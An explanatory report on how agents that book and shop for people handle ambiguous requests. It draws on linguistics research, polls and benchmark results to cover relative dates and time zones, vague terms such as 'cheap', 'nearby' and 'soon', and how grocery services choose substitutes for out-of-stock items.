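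The reference moment can differ from the time the principal sent his message. If he forwards an email that his sister wrote on Monday, her "see you tomorrow" means Tuesday, whichever day he forwards it. A conversation can also move the reference moment. *An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution* gives rules from the 1990s for interpreting conversations in which people arrange meetings. Under one rule, a weekday means the next one after the date of the conversation, so "How about Wednesday at 2?" on Monday 19 August means 2 p.m. on the 21st.

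The journal version of *An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution* includes a conversation in which one speaker asks, "How is the next week?", and the weekdays mentioned afterwards fall between 21 and 25 April. Counting from the date of the conversation puts them a week too early. People who labelled such conversations agreed on the starting weekday 96% of the time, so the full conversation usually seems to make the day clear. An agent that sees only the last message may not have enough information to work it out.

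### "Tomorrow" at half past eleven

At 23:30 on Wednesday 9 December 2026, a user in New York asks an agent to book a table for tomorrow, meaning Thursday 10 December. Many servers run on UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the standard from which time zones are counted), which is five hours ahead of New York in winter. A clock set to UTC already shows 04:30 on Thursday, so an agent that relies on it adds a day and books Friday.

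In New York, the same agent would get "tomorrow" right from midnight until 7 p.m., when the UTC date changes to the next day. A developer who tested it only during office hours would never see the fault. For a user in Tokyo, nine hours ahead of UTC, the fault appears between midnight and 9 a.m., when the agent books the current day instead of the next one.

Even with the right clock, "tomorrow" can be ambiguous. If the New Yorker types it at 00:30, an hour later, and hasn't been to bed yet, he may well mean Thursday, although the calendar answer is Friday.

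"Tomorrow" can mean different dates to people in different time zones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what ‘next’ week means* gives the example of someone in Boston talking to someone in Tokyo at 9 p.m. Boston time on a Monday. "Tomorrow" is Tuesday in Boston and Wednesday in Tokyo.

When a user books something at a physical place in another time zone, that place's local time is the better default. A New Yorker who wants a table in Los Angeles at 7 p.m. on Saturday almost certainly means 7 p.m. in Los Angeles. An agent that treats this as New York time and converts it will book the table for 4 p.m. A request for a video call with someone in Los Angeles at 7 p.m. is less clear, because the user might be at home and mean New York time.

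### Is "next Friday" this week or next?

On that Wednesday evening, "next Friday" can mean 11 or 18 December. According to The Christian Science Monitor, some speakers count from the current day, so they mean the first Friday to arrive. Others count from the current week, so they call 11 December "this Friday" and 18 December "next Friday".

Geography is a poor way to choose between the two dates. The article associates the later date with Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States, and the earlier one with southern England, but a few paragraphs later it groups the United States with southern England. According to Michigan Public (2017), usage guides call "next" ambiguous, so they don't settle the question either.

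The number of days until the named day also matters. *See you next Tuesday* (Wohlin, 2019), a bachelor's thesis, found that people disagreed most about "next" when the nearer day was three or four days away, and least when it was one day away. Antidote's *There's Always Next Week* (2020) offers an explanation for the one-day case. On a Friday, a speaker would normally call the following day "tomorrow", so "next Saturday" must mean the Saturday after that.

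The agent can therefore go wrong in a second way by relying on the UTC clock. In UTC it is already Thursday, so 11 December is "tomorrow" and the agent has good reason to choose the 18th. For the user it is still Wednesday, and both dates are possible.

YouGov's *Younger Britons back 'this weekend', but older folks prefer 'next weekend'* measures a similar disagreement. On a Monday and Tuesday in September, the pollster asked Britons what they would call the coming weekend, and 56% said "next weekend" while 40% said "this weekend". For the weekend after that, 23% used "next weekend". Among people aged 18 to 29, only 30% called the coming weekend "next weekend", and 49% used the phrase for the following one.

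Suppose someone is equally likely to want either weekend and uses words as people did in the poll. If they ask for "next weekend", the probability that they mean the coming one is 56 / (56 + 23), or 71%. For someone under 30, it is 30 / (30 + 49), or 38%. The best guess is therefore the coming weekend for Britons in general and the one after it for people under 30, but it would still be wrong 29% and 38% of the time, respectively.

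### When a meeting moves "forward two days"

Requests to change a booking can be just as unclear. If a principal asks to move next Wednesday's dinner "forward two days", he could mean Monday or Friday. Psychologists have studied almost the same question since 1998, when McGlone and Harding asked people about a Wednesday meeting.

People who picture themselves moving into the future take "forward" to mean later, so they say the meeting is on Friday, while people who picture events coming towards them move the meeting closer and say Monday. *Moving beyond Next Wednesday* (Feist and Duffy, 2015) describes the original experiment, in which participants first read sentences that used one of these pictures, such as a sentence about passing a deadline. Their answers depended on which picture the sentences used.

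Boroditsky, Ramscar and Frank (2001), in *The Roles of Body and Mind in Abstract Thought*, then asked people the question in situations that might encourage one picture or the other. Medimorec (2021), in *The Effects of Day of the Week on Temporal Ambiguity Resolution*, looked at whether it mattered which day people were asked.

| Study | Participants | Situation | Answered Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
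| Boroditsky and colleagues | 239 students | Imagined pulling a chair towards them | 33% |
| | | Imagined riding the chair | 57% |
| Boroditsky and colleagues | 333 people at San Francisco airport | Waiting for someone to arrive | 51% |
| | | Waiting to depart | 62% |
| | | Had just flown in | 76% |
| Boroditsky and colleagues | 53 racetrack visitors | Had placed no bets | 50% |
| | | Had bet on three or more races | 76% |
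| Medimorec | 208 people in the United States | Asked on a Monday | 53% |
| | | Asked on a Friday | 71% |

Moving seems to matter less than thinking about moving. Boroditsky and colleagues had 78 students either ride an office chair or pull one towards them with a rope, and 55% of those who rode and 58% of those who pulled said Friday. *Does movement influence representations of time and space?* likewise found that body movements made no difference among 198 people.

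*Wednesday's Meeting Really Is on Friday*, a meta-analysis by Stickles and Lewis (2018), found that about 54% of English speakers said Friday in studies that gave no further context. An agent that always chose Friday would be wrong nearly half the time. Even for travellers who had just landed, it would be four days off for about one in four. Real requests often contain more clues than the experiment did, such as a delayed flight. Without such a clue, the agent has no good basis for choosing and should find out whether the principal means earlier or later.

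### Midnight, nights and 03/04

Midnight can cause confusion even when everyone agrees on the day of the week. "Friday at midnight" can mean the minute Friday begins or the minute it ends. By the usual convention, 12 a.m. is midnight and 12 p.m. is noon, so a flight at 12:05 a.m. on Friday leaves during what most people would call Thursday night. If the agent books it and reports only "Friday, 12:05", the principal could arrive at the airport on Friday evening, almost a day late.

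Overnight flights also arrive on a later date than they depart. A flight that leaves New York at 19:00 on Thursday reaches London at about 07:00 on Friday. The principal normally needs a hotel from Friday night, but if he wants to sleep as soon as he lands, he may have to pay for Thursday night too. Crossing the Pacific can add another day. A flight that leaves Los Angeles late on Thursday reaches Sydney on Saturday morning.

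People often plan trips in days, but hotels sell nights, so "three days in Chicago from Friday" takes two nights if the traveler goes home on Sunday and three if they stay until Monday. "This weekend" could mean Friday to Sunday or just Saturday night, and in some countries the weekend is Friday and Saturday. According to Antidote, the international standard starts the week on Monday, but many calendars start it on Sunday, so "Sunday of this week" can refer to two different days.

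Then the agent has to enter the date. An American site reads 03/04/2027 as 4 March, and a British one reads it as 3 April. A site that puts the day first should reject 12/18/2026, because there is no eighteenth month. But on 132 days a year, the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, so swapping them gives another real date. If that date is also in the future, the site has no reason to reject it.

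Clock changes usually cause smaller errors. New York's clocks went forward on Sunday 8 March 2026. At 18:00 the day before, "the same time tomorrow" meant 18:00 on Sunday, but adding 24 hours gives 19:00. The hour between 02:00 and 03:00 didn't exist that Sunday, and in autumn one hour happens twice. These hours matter more for night buses and early flights than for dinner reservations.

### What a standard format can't settle

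Standard formats prevent some of these errors by recording dates precisely. TimeML, a markup scheme for events and times in text, can label "tomorrow" in a message of 9 December with the value 2026-12-10 and link it to the date it is counted from. This makes the first three steps easier to check. For "next Friday", however, the label contains whichever date the person or program chose.

ISO 8601, the international standard for writing dates and times, puts the year first, then the month, then the day. In this format, 7 p.m. in New York on 10 December 2026 is 2026-12-10T19:00:00-05:00. The "-05:00" means five hours behind UTC, so the string identifies the same moment anywhere in the world.

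The "-05:00" doesn't identify a place, though. Lima is five hours behind UTC all year, while New York is four hours behind in summer. For a weekly booking that continues into spring, the agent should store a named zone, such as "America/New_York", which is linked to the rules for clock changes. Even then, governments can change the rules, and the agent may still have misunderstood which zone the principal meant.

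All three methods record someone's interpretation of the relative date, so a timestamp that is exact to the second can still be for the wrong week.

### How well do language models handle dates?

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven language models on CivilTime-Bench, a set of questions about time zones, clock changes, working days and relative weekdays. The next table shows the results on 500 realistic questions, which GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. The second column shows the results when the prompt also explained the time rules and the required answer format.

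| Model | Minimal prompt | Rules and format explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 63.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | 0.0% | 28.8% |

Llama scored zero because it repeated the prompt instead of answering. Formatting explains only part of the other low scores. With the longer prompt, Phi-4 gave every answer in an accepted format, but 55% were still wrong.

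Relative weekdays were hard for the smaller models. On a separate set of 10,000 computer-generated questions, Mistral did best of three open models on phrases such as "the Monday after next", answering 24.2% correctly. None of the three correctly answered more than 1.9% of the questions about crossing the international date line or more than 3.0% of those about working days.

Worked examples helped some models. With eight examples of the same type of question, Qwen's score on the realistic questions rose from 10.2% to 51.8%. Training on 60,011 generated questions helped less than it first appeared to. After the training, Llama got 86.6% on new questions from the same generator but only 39.6% on the realistic ones.

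These scores probably understate what a good booking agent can do. Newer models have replaced all seven, and the prompting tests limited answers to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), which left little room to reason step by step. A model that found the right day but the wrong hour got no credit. The benchmark also accepts only one answer for "next Monday", although people disagree about what such phrases mean, so some answers marked wrong may reflect the other common reading.

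The form of the question also matters. In a rerun of an older test called TRAM, GPT-5-nano answered 89.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly but only 43.6% of those that required a short written answer. Filling in a date field is closer to the short-answer format, because the agent has no list of four answers to choose from.

Other tests vary how dates are written. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces 15,000 questions in five languages, with several date formats and the Gregorian, Hijri and Chinese lunar calendars. *PRIMETIME* (2025) uses untidy dates like those people type. In one example, a user needs 250 days to prepare for an event on "11th.february.2023" and plans to start on 15 July 2022, which is too late because it leaves only 211 days.

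*PRIMETIME* argues for having the model do this arithmetic itself, because sending it to another program adds cost and complexity. That seems a poor trade for a booking, since a standard calendar function can count the days exactly, and running it costs far less than booking the wrong hotel night.

A calendar function still needs the right starting point, which these tests tend to supply. CivilTime-Bench states the current date, time and zone whenever a question depends on them. *PACE* (2026), a benchmark about hidden conflicts in users' requests, resolves phrases such as "this Friday" from a fixed reference date. It uses "the most natural interpretation for an ordinary assistant user", which assumes that such an interpretation exists. Under its rules, a booking request that would fall in the past is invalid and should preferably be repaired, for example by substituting an explicit date.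 A model could do well on both benchmarks and still book Friday for the New Yorker who wanted Thursday, because that error comes from the clock the model was given.

### Repeat the weekday, the full date and the zone

The easiest remedy is for the agent to write out the full date and time as it understands them before it books, for example "Thursday 10 December 2026, 7 p.m., New York time". The weekday, date, time and time zone each help catch a different kind of error. If the service already has a confirmation step, this line can go there.

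| Error | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| "Tomorrow" counted from the wrong day | The weekday |
| "Next Friday" a week early or late | The date, since both days are Fridays |
| Wednesday's dinner moved to Friday instead of Monday | The weekday |
| 3 April booked as 4 March | The month written as a word |
| A table in Los Angeles at 4 p.m. instead of 7 p.m. | The time and zone |
| A hotel booked for the night of an overnight flight | The flight's arrival day next to the check-in day |
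| One hotel night too few | The check-out day and the number of nights |

Stating the weekday is useful even when the agent has made no mistake. Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins, in *Mental Representations of Weekdays* (2015), found that people often lose track of which day it is, especially from Tuesday to Thursday. A user who thinks it is Thursday when it is Wednesday will say "tomorrow" when he wants Friday, and seeing "Thursday 10 December" gives him a chance to notice the error.

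When the agent gives a time of midnight, it should specify which night it means, such as "the night between Thursday and Friday". It should also take the date from the site's booking page. If it repeats the date it intended to enter, it could tell the principal "Saturday 3 April" when the site is holding a room for Thursday 4 March.

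## What do "cheap", "nearby" and "soon" mean to an agent?

A principal who types "next Friday" has a date in mind, even if the agent can't tell which one, but one who asks for "a cheap hotel in Manhattan on Friday night" may have no particular price in mind. He would be happy to pay $120 and annoyed to pay $400, but he probably couldn't say at what price a room stops being cheap, and the agent still has to book one at an exact price.

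Suppose it finds these five hotels, invented for the example.

| Price | Review score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| $110 | 6.1 |
| $140 | 8.2 |
| $190 | 8.4 |
| $260 | 8.9 |
| $400 | 9.3 |

### A scale, a comparison class and a standard

"Cheap" is a gradable term, so its meaning depends on a scale, a comparison class and a standard. For a cheap hotel room, the scale is price, and the comparison class is whatever the speaker is comparing the room with, such as rooms in Manhattan hotels. The standard is the point on the scale where the word starts to apply.

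The linguist Christopher Kennedy has worked out how the rest of a sentence can set the standard for a word like "long". Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, give the examples of a pole that is "longer than this knife" or "too long to fit in the rack". Each phrase sets an exact length, whereas "That pole is long" leaves the standard to the context. Requests for a hotel also differ in whether they set an exact standard.

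| Request | What sets the standard | Which of the five hotels fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheap" | The context | $110 does, $400 doesn't, and $190 is debatable |
| "Cheaper" | The price of some other room | $110 and $140, if he has just turned down the $190 room |
| "Cheapest" | The lowest price in the search | $110 |
| "Under $150" | The number | $110 and $140 |
| "Good value" | How much he would pay for quality | Probably $140 |

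"Cheaper" doesn't imply "cheap", since a $260 room is cheaper than a $400 one. "Good value" depends on review score as well as price. The $140 hotel costs $30 more than the $110 one and scores 2.1 points higher, which works out to about $14 a point. It is the best choice for anyone willing to pay between $14 and $171 for another point. The values that Kireyev inferred from models' hotel choices imply that GPT-5.4 would pick the $140 hotel, but GPT-5.4 Mini would pick the $260 one.

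The comparison class can matter more than the word "cheap" itself. A Manhattan hotel room is cheap at $140, but a hostel bed at that price is outrageously expensive. *Fixing free parameters*, a chapter of an online textbook on models of language, includes data on what people expect various goods to cost. The most likely price was around $38 for a sweater and $625 for a laptop, so $100 is expensive for a sweater and suspiciously cheap for a laptop.

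Speakers rarely name the comparison class. "A cheap five-star hotel" must mean cheap for a five-star hotel, because hardly any are cheap compared with hotels in general. But if the principal lives in a small town in Ohio, "a cheap hotel in Manhattan" could mean cheap for Manhattan or cheap compared with what he usually pays. There may be no hotel that is cheap in the second sense, and he would want to know that before the agent books anything.

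Even young children adjust the standard to the comparison class. In *Compositionality and statistics in adjective acquisition*, Barner and Snedeker (2008) showed four-year-olds nine unfamiliar objects called "pimwits", from one to nine inches high, and asked for the tall and short ones. Adding four taller or shorter pimwits shifted the children's choices. Adding objects that looked different also shifted their choices if those objects were called pimwits, but not if they had a different name.

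If agents respond to labels in a similar way, a booking site could change which prices they treat as cheap by listing hostels under "hotels". An agent could also judge prices against only the first page of results, so $400 may look cheap if that page shows only luxury hotels.

### Why there is no exact cut-off

Xiang and colleagues describe a garden shop that sells poles from one to three metres long, in one-centimetre steps. A customer would call some long and others not long, but would hesitate over the ones in between, even with every length marked. More information about the poles doesn't remove these borderline cases.

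Other gaps in a sentence can be filled completely. When a ranger at a state park in Indiana asks a visitor "Are you a resident?", the visitor only has to fill in "of Indiana". An agent can look for a missing detail like that and find it, but it can't find the exact limit of "cheap" in past bookings, because there may not be one. If $140 is cheap, surely $141 is too, and so is $142, but repeating that step 260 times would make the $400 room cheap.

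Some gradable words have a natural end point. People say "completely empty" but not "completely long", which Kennedy's account explains by the fact that the scale for emptiness has a maximum and the scale for length doesn't. "Refundable" seems to belong with "empty", since a room can be fully refundable, so "fully refundable" is a sensible starting point for an agent when a principal asks for a refundable room. The agent still needs the context. Xiang and colleagues note that a theatre owner might complain that the house was empty when a few seats were taken, but shouldn't say so to a detective looking for a suspect.

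### Working out the price and the threshold together

A listener learns something from "cheap" despite not knowing the threshold. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman explain how by extending the Rational Speech Acts model, so that the listener infers the price and the threshold at the same time. Here *s* is the price the speaker has in mind, θ is the threshold, β is his rationality, as before, and *C* is the cost of bothering to say "cheap":

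S₁("cheap" | *s*, θ) ∝ exp(β · (log L₀(*s* | "cheap", θ) − *C*))

L₁(*s*, θ | "cheap") ∝ P(*s*) · P(θ) · S₁("cheap" | *s*, θ)

The literal listener L₀ knows the threshold and rules out every price above it. The speaker S₁ can say "cheap" or say nothing about price. The pragmatic listener L₁ considers every combination of price and threshold, and gives more weight to those in which the speaker would have good reason to say "cheap".

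The five-hotel example assumes that each price is equally likely beforehand, and so is each threshold. *Fixing free parameters* uses β = 2 and *C* = 1. If the threshold is $110, "cheap" identifies a single hotel, so a speaker who has that hotel in mind says it 77% of the time. If the threshold is $400, the word rules out nothing, and he says it only 12% of the time.

| Price | Chance he says "cheap" if this is the threshold | Probability that he has this price in mind | Probability that this is the threshold |
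|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 77% | 47% | 20% |
| $140 | 46% | 27% | 24% |
| $190 | 27% | 15% | 22% |
| $260 | 17% | 8% | 18% |
| $400 | 12% | 3% | 16% |

To get the third column, the listener adds up the chances for every threshold under which a price is cheap. A price of $110 is cheap under all five thresholds, which gives 1.80, while $400 is cheap only under the last, which gives 0.12. Dividing each sum by the total for all the hotels, 3.80, gives the probabilities.

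Hearing "cheap" lowers the listener's expected price from $220 to about $151. Each hotel started with a 20% chance of being the one meant, and the $110 hotel is now the most likely, at slightly under 50%. But the listener has learned very little about the threshold for "cheap", which could plausibly be any of the five prices. An agent that reads "cheap" and sets a limit of $150 is therefore assuming a threshold it has little evidence for.

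Past bookings can change the answer. Suppose they suggest that the principal usually pays mid-range prices, so the probabilities start at 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. After "cheap", they become 30%, 32%, 28%, 8% and 2%. The best guess is now narrowly the $140 hotel rather than the cheapest one.

These figures are uncertain. Doubling *C* in the original example raises the figure for the $110 hotel from 47% to 59%, and Xiang and colleagues say that no theory predicts what *C* should be. The model also leaves out quality. It was built for descriptions ("I found a cheap hotel"), so applying it to a request assumes that the principal has a price in mind.

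Xiang and colleagues compared models of this kind with people's judgments. The models predicted what listeners learn from a gradable adjective better than they predicted whether people would call a statement containing it true. Adding Kennedy's rules about end points improved the models. An agent with the same weakness would guess fairly well what price the principal expects to pay, but less well whether he would agree that $190 is cheap.

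### Two ways to get "cheap" wrong

An agent makes a silent assumption when it turns "cheap" into "$150 or less" without telling the principal. Booking sites encourage this because their price filters only accept numbers. If a sixth hotel costs $152, has a score of 9.0 and is beside the station, the filter removes it and the principal never learns that it existed.

An agent that sorts by price and books the top result is reading "cheap" literally. The $110 hotel is cheap, so the booking satisfies the request, but most people who ask for a cheap hotel would pay another $30 to avoid one that guests rate 6.1. Someone who wanted the lowest price regardless of comfort could have typed "cheapest". The agent also silently assumes that quality doesn't matter.

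### "Nearby" needs a starting point and "soon" needs a reason

Distance can be measured in a straight line, by walking time or by transit time. A hotel on the Queens side of the East River can be about a kilometre in a straight line from a meeting in Midtown Manhattan. Walking there means crossing a bridge and takes an hour or so, while the subway takes a few minutes. An agent that ranks hotels by straight-line distance would call the hotel nearby, and so would most New Yorkers who take the subway, but someone who hates the subway wouldn't.

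"Nearby" also doesn't specify where to measure from. If the principal is still at home in Ohio before a trip, his phone's location doesn't help, and the agent has to choose whether to measure from the meeting, the station or the middle of the map. The distance depends on the comparison class as well, since a nearby café is five minutes away and a nearby airport might be an hour away.

With "soon", the agent usually has to trade time against money. Suppose a shop offers delivery tomorrow for $12, on Thursday for $4, or next week for free. A principal who writes "I need printer ink soon" might be about to run out, or might have a contract to print on Friday morning. In the second case, Thursday is as good as tomorrow and next week is too late, so choosing the $12 option wastes $8. Operator made a smaller mistake of this kind when it paid a $3 priority fee on Fowler's eggs.

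Knowing about the contract turns a vague word into an exact limit, just as the size of the rack determines which poles are too long. An agent can sometimes find the purpose of a request in a calendar or an email. "Near enough to walk with a suitcase" and "in time for Friday" are far easier to act on than "nearby" and "soon".

### How language models turn vague words into numbers

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, converts such words into actions. The model controlled how a simulated team divided its time among three tasks. Tabach told it that architects should spend more time on innovation, using one of ten words such as "slightly" or "substantially" to say how much more, and recorded the share of time the model set.

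The ten words produced only five different typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50% of a team's time, which is a strange result for "slightly more". "Drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70%. Stronger words generally produced larger numbers, but "moderately" came out lower than "slightly", at 45%.

When the instruction included the current share, that share usually affected the result more than the choice of word. At 0% or 5%, strong words moved the allocation about 40 percentage points further than weak ones. At 75%, all ten words led to 80%. At 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. Weak words always produced a small adjustment at that level, while several strong words produced none, so a more forceful request could lead to a smaller change.

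An agent with the same habits might treat "slightly cheaper" and "somewhat cheaper" as the same instruction and respond mainly to the price the principal mentioned. That may be reasonable, and people might do the same, but Tabach had no human answers to compare with. Tabach also tested only one model, on an artificial task, and Anthropic has since released more capable models.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares models with people, though on words about probability. It asked 19 models to assign numbers to 11 expressions, such as "unlikely" and "possible". The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but gave numbers that were too high for "unlikely" and "improbable". They disagreed most about "possible", which people also understand in two ways.

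Asking the models to explain their answers made each model more consistent but reduced agreement between models. If the same holds for "cheap", an agent that reasons before it searches may consistently apply its model's own standard, which has nothing to do with what the user considers cheap. The user would notice only by switching to another agent.

### WebMall: vague requests and lowest prices

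*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on loosely worded shopping requests in four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers. In one task, the agent must find compact keyboards suited to working remotely with a laptop. In another, it must find the cheapest offer for each "mid-tier" Nvidia gaming graphics card in the 4000 series. An agent completes a search task only if it returns every correct offer and no others.

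In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) ran the same tasks with other models. The table shows completion rates for agents that used the shops' ordinary web pages, read them as structured text and could keep notes.

| Model | Precisely described products | Vague searches | Cheapest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 55% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 69% | 44% | 54% |
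| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 42% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 32% | 50% |

Every model did worst on the vague searches. GPT-5 beat the newer GPT-5.4, possibly because it spent longer on each task, averaging 522 seconds against 165. Scores also depended on the set-up. GPT-5.4 reached 64% on vague searches without the notes, and GPT-5 reached 74% when it could query an index of all the shops' pages instead of browsing them. GPT-4.1 ranged from 11% to 37% depending on how it got its information. Newer models have since replaced all six.

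The result for the "vague" group is less relevant to "cheap" than the group's name makes it sound. Only eight of the 19 tasks have loosely worded requirements. The rest ask for substitutes or compatible parts, such as a processor that fits a given motherboard, and are difficult for technical reasons. Steiner and colleagues classified the wrong products that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 returned in this group, and those that failed the requirements outnumbered those that were "subjectively wrong" by more than two to one.

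Exact scoring is also poorly suited to borderline cases. Experts decided which keyboards count as compact and which graphics cards as mid-tier, and an agent that included one doubtful keyboard failed the task. In its best set-up for vague searches, GPT-5.4 found 83% of the correct offers on average, and 88% of what it returned was correct. Shoppers would often have been satisfied with such a list.

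The "cheapest" tasks have a clear answer once the agent knows which products qualify, but even the best-scoring agent failed to complete a quarter of them. Agents overlooked relevant offers and also chose the wrong one from those they had found. Replacing "cheap" with "cheapest" therefore makes a request more precise, but it still isn't easy for an agent to complete.

### A number, a range or a question

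An agent can hardly avoid using numbers, since the booking site requires them. But it can search with a looser price limit than the one it uses to choose. Reading a few more listings takes an agent almost no effort, so it can search up to $260 and decide afterwards how to apply "cheap". A tight filter would save little effort and would exclude the $152 hotel from the results.

If the principal will look at the results, a short range of options seems the best response to "cheap". In the worked example, the three lowest-priced hotels cover 89% of the probability, while the lowest-priced alone covers 47%. The agent could show all three and point out that $30 more buys a much better-reviewed hotel, while the next $50 buys very little. This also suits a principal who hasn't yet decided how much quality is worth to him.

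A user who is asked "What's your budget?" may not have one. If he says "$150" just to get past the question, the agent will treat that number as a hard limit, though he never really held it. Questions about purpose are easier to answer accurately. For example, the agent can ask whether he needs the ink by a particular day instead of asking him to invent a cutoff for "soon".

If the principal wants the room booked without another message, the agent has to choose, and for most people the $140 hotel is a better guess than the cheapest one or any hotel that passes a filter. The agent should explain its choice in terms he can dispute, for example, "I booked the $140 hotel. There was one for $110, but its reviews were poor." If the booking is refundable, he can still switch to the cheaper one.

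## How do grocery services decide on substitutes?

Online grocers were choosing products for absent customers long before AI agents were. A product can sell out between the time a customer orders it and the time the shop packs the order. The shop typically discovers this a few hours before delivery, after the customer has finished shopping (Hoang and Breugelmans, 2022, *Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock*). Whoever packs the order knows what the customer asked for but usually not why, and an AI agent with a short instruction is in much the same position.

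### From the empty shelf to the front door

Instacart, whose shoppers buy groceries in other companies' stores, lets customers choose one of three settings for each item in case it is unavailable. The shopper chooses the replacement under "best match", and the customer names one in advance under "specific item". Under "refund", the customer pays nothing for the missing item, though the shopper may still suggest a replacement for approval. These settings carry over to future orders, and a shopper choosing the best match also uses replacements the customer approved in the past.

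In the store, Instacart's app recommends a replacement or a refund. The shopper can also scan up to three alternatives, according to the company's *Providing a more straightforward replacements experience*. The customer receives all of them and can approve the shopper's choice or ask for a different one. If the customer complains about a replacement that the app recommended, Instacart removes any rating below five stars. Shoppers therefore have good reason to follow the app, so a substitute that seems to be the shopper's choice may come from a ranking system.

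Walmart's *Preselect your order substitutions* describes the same basic choice between a best match, a preselected item and no substitute. Customers can approve or reject a replacement through the app or by text while the shopper is still in the store. If they don't reply, the system automatically accepts the substitution, according to Walmart's *Items rejected by customer*, a help page for drivers.

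Other services also have to decide what happens when nobody answers. Shipt's *What are substitution preferences?* makes contacting the customer the default, while best match is the default at Walmart Canada. At DoorDash, customers can choose "Contact Me", but the shopper may pick a substitute if they don't respond, according to DoorDash's *What are customer substitution preferences?*

British supermarkets rely more on customers refusing unwanted substitutes at delivery. Tesco customers can turn substitutions off, or leave a note saying which product to pick instead. The driver points out any substitutes, and customers can hand back the ones they don't want for a refund, according to Tesco's *I've received something I didn't order*. But customers of Whoosh, Tesco's rapid delivery service, have to accept everything and phone for a refund. Sainsbury's emails customers a list of substitutes once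 it has picked the order, and they must refuse any they don't want before the driver hands them over, according to its *Substitution promise terms and conditions*.

The services also differ in who pays when the replacement costs more. The Ocado entry comes from *Pizza for peaches*, a comparison that the British consumer group Which? based on its 2023 supermarket survey.

| Service | If the replacement costs more | If the customer doesn't want it |
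|---|---|---|
| Instacart | The customer pays the difference | Declines it or asks for another in the app |
| Walmart Canada | The customer pays the higher price | Refuses it at pickup, or requests a refund after delivery |
| Tesco | The customer pays the original price, except in some multi-buy deals | Hands it back to the driver |
| Sainsbury's | The customer pays the higher price and gets a voucher for the difference, up to £99.99 per order | Hands it back to the driver |
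| Ocado (2023) | The customer pays the higher price | Hands it back to the driver |

Walmart's American page mentions "no extra charge" as one possible outcome but doesn't make clear when it applies. Walmart's drivers leave unwanted items with the customer, who can ask for a refund.

Setting a replacement for every item gives customers the most control, but it is tedious. In the Baymard Institute's usability testing of online grocery shopping, one participant wanted no substitutions, but Instacart's mobile site had set every item to "best match". She felt she would have to go through the items one by one or not order there.

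### How shops rank the candidates

The simplest way to rank substitutes is with a fixed list. Easybins' *What is the substitutions policy?* puts the same product in a slightly different size first, then a different brand with the same flavour or other key attribute. *If I allow a substitute, how does this work?*, from the New Zealand grocer Farro, gives the example of replacing one brand's "blue top" milk with another's. Under both policies, the kind of product matters more than the brand.

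Larger companies use software to work out how much each factor should count. Walmart (2021) described a system that uses deep learning to choose substitutes based on hundreds of variables, including size, type, brand, price, current stock, what shoppers in general choose and what the individual customer prefers. The system asks the customer to approve its choice and learns from the answer.

Customers' answers about substitutions are a useful signal, but an acceptance rate based on them could be misleading. It would count substitutions the system accepted because the customer was in a meeting and didn't reply, and unwanted products the customer kept because returning them was too much trouble, unless the company removed these cases.

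Ranking systems also need a rule for when a similar product stops being a substitute. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) includes instructions for sorting search results into four groups: exact matches, substitutes, complements and irrelevant products. A fleece counts as a substitute for a sweater because it does the same job, even though it doesn't fully match the description. Wheat bread is irrelevant to someone searching for gluten-free bread because it fails a central requirement. It is hard to know which requirement is central, and two products can differ on it while having nearly everything else in common.

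### What shoppers accept in experiments

Hoang and Breugelmans ran the most direct test of substitution rules. They had 3,405 British grocery shoppers each buy one kind of product in a simulated online shop, then told them that an item they had chosen was out of stock and showed them a replacement, which they accepted or rejected. The replacement was either the same brand in a different flavour or a similar flavour from another brand. The shoppers had already listed their purchases from the past 12 months, so the researchers could check whether the replacement was among those purchases.

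The table shows the share of shoppers who accepted a replacement. Each replacement is counted twice, once by its flavour or brand and once by whether the shopper had bought it before.

| Product | Same flavour, other brand | Same brand, other flavour | Bought before | Not bought before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 41% | 21% | 62% | 29% |
| Crisps | 65% | 35% | 81% | 49% |
| Frozen pizza | 79% | 63% | 88% | 64% |
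| Margarine | 56% | 65% | 84% | 50% |
| Ketchup | 55% | 71% | 84% | 56% |

Flavour mattered more for cereal, crisps and pizza, which come in many flavours that people like or dislike. Brand mattered more for margarine and ketchup, which come in few varieties and where shoppers care more about quality and price. So no single order of priorities suits every product. When the flavour stayed the same, people were also more willing to accept the supermarket's own cereal or crisps than another well-known brand, but for margarine and ketchup they were more willing to accept the other well-known brand.

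The researchers separated these effects with a logit model, the same kind of model that Kireyev used for hotel choices:

Pr(accept) = e<sup>*U*</sup> / (1 + e<sup>*U*</sup>)

*U* measures how attractive the replacement is. For margarine, *U* is 0.44 when the brand stays the same, which gives a 61% chance of acceptance. Switching to the supermarket's own margarine of the same type lowers *U* by 0.73 and the chance to 43%. If the shopper has bought the same-brand replacement before, *U* rises by 0.89 and the chance rises from 61% to 79%. These figures assume all other variables are zero, although the measure of shopping frequency can't be lower than one, so the differences are more informative than the levels.

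Choosing a good replacement takes more than knowing what a shopper has bought before. Among shoppers who had previously bought something suitable, picking one of their past purchases at random gave an average acceptance rate of 66%. The researchers' full set of rules, which also considers flavour and brand, raised this to 75%.

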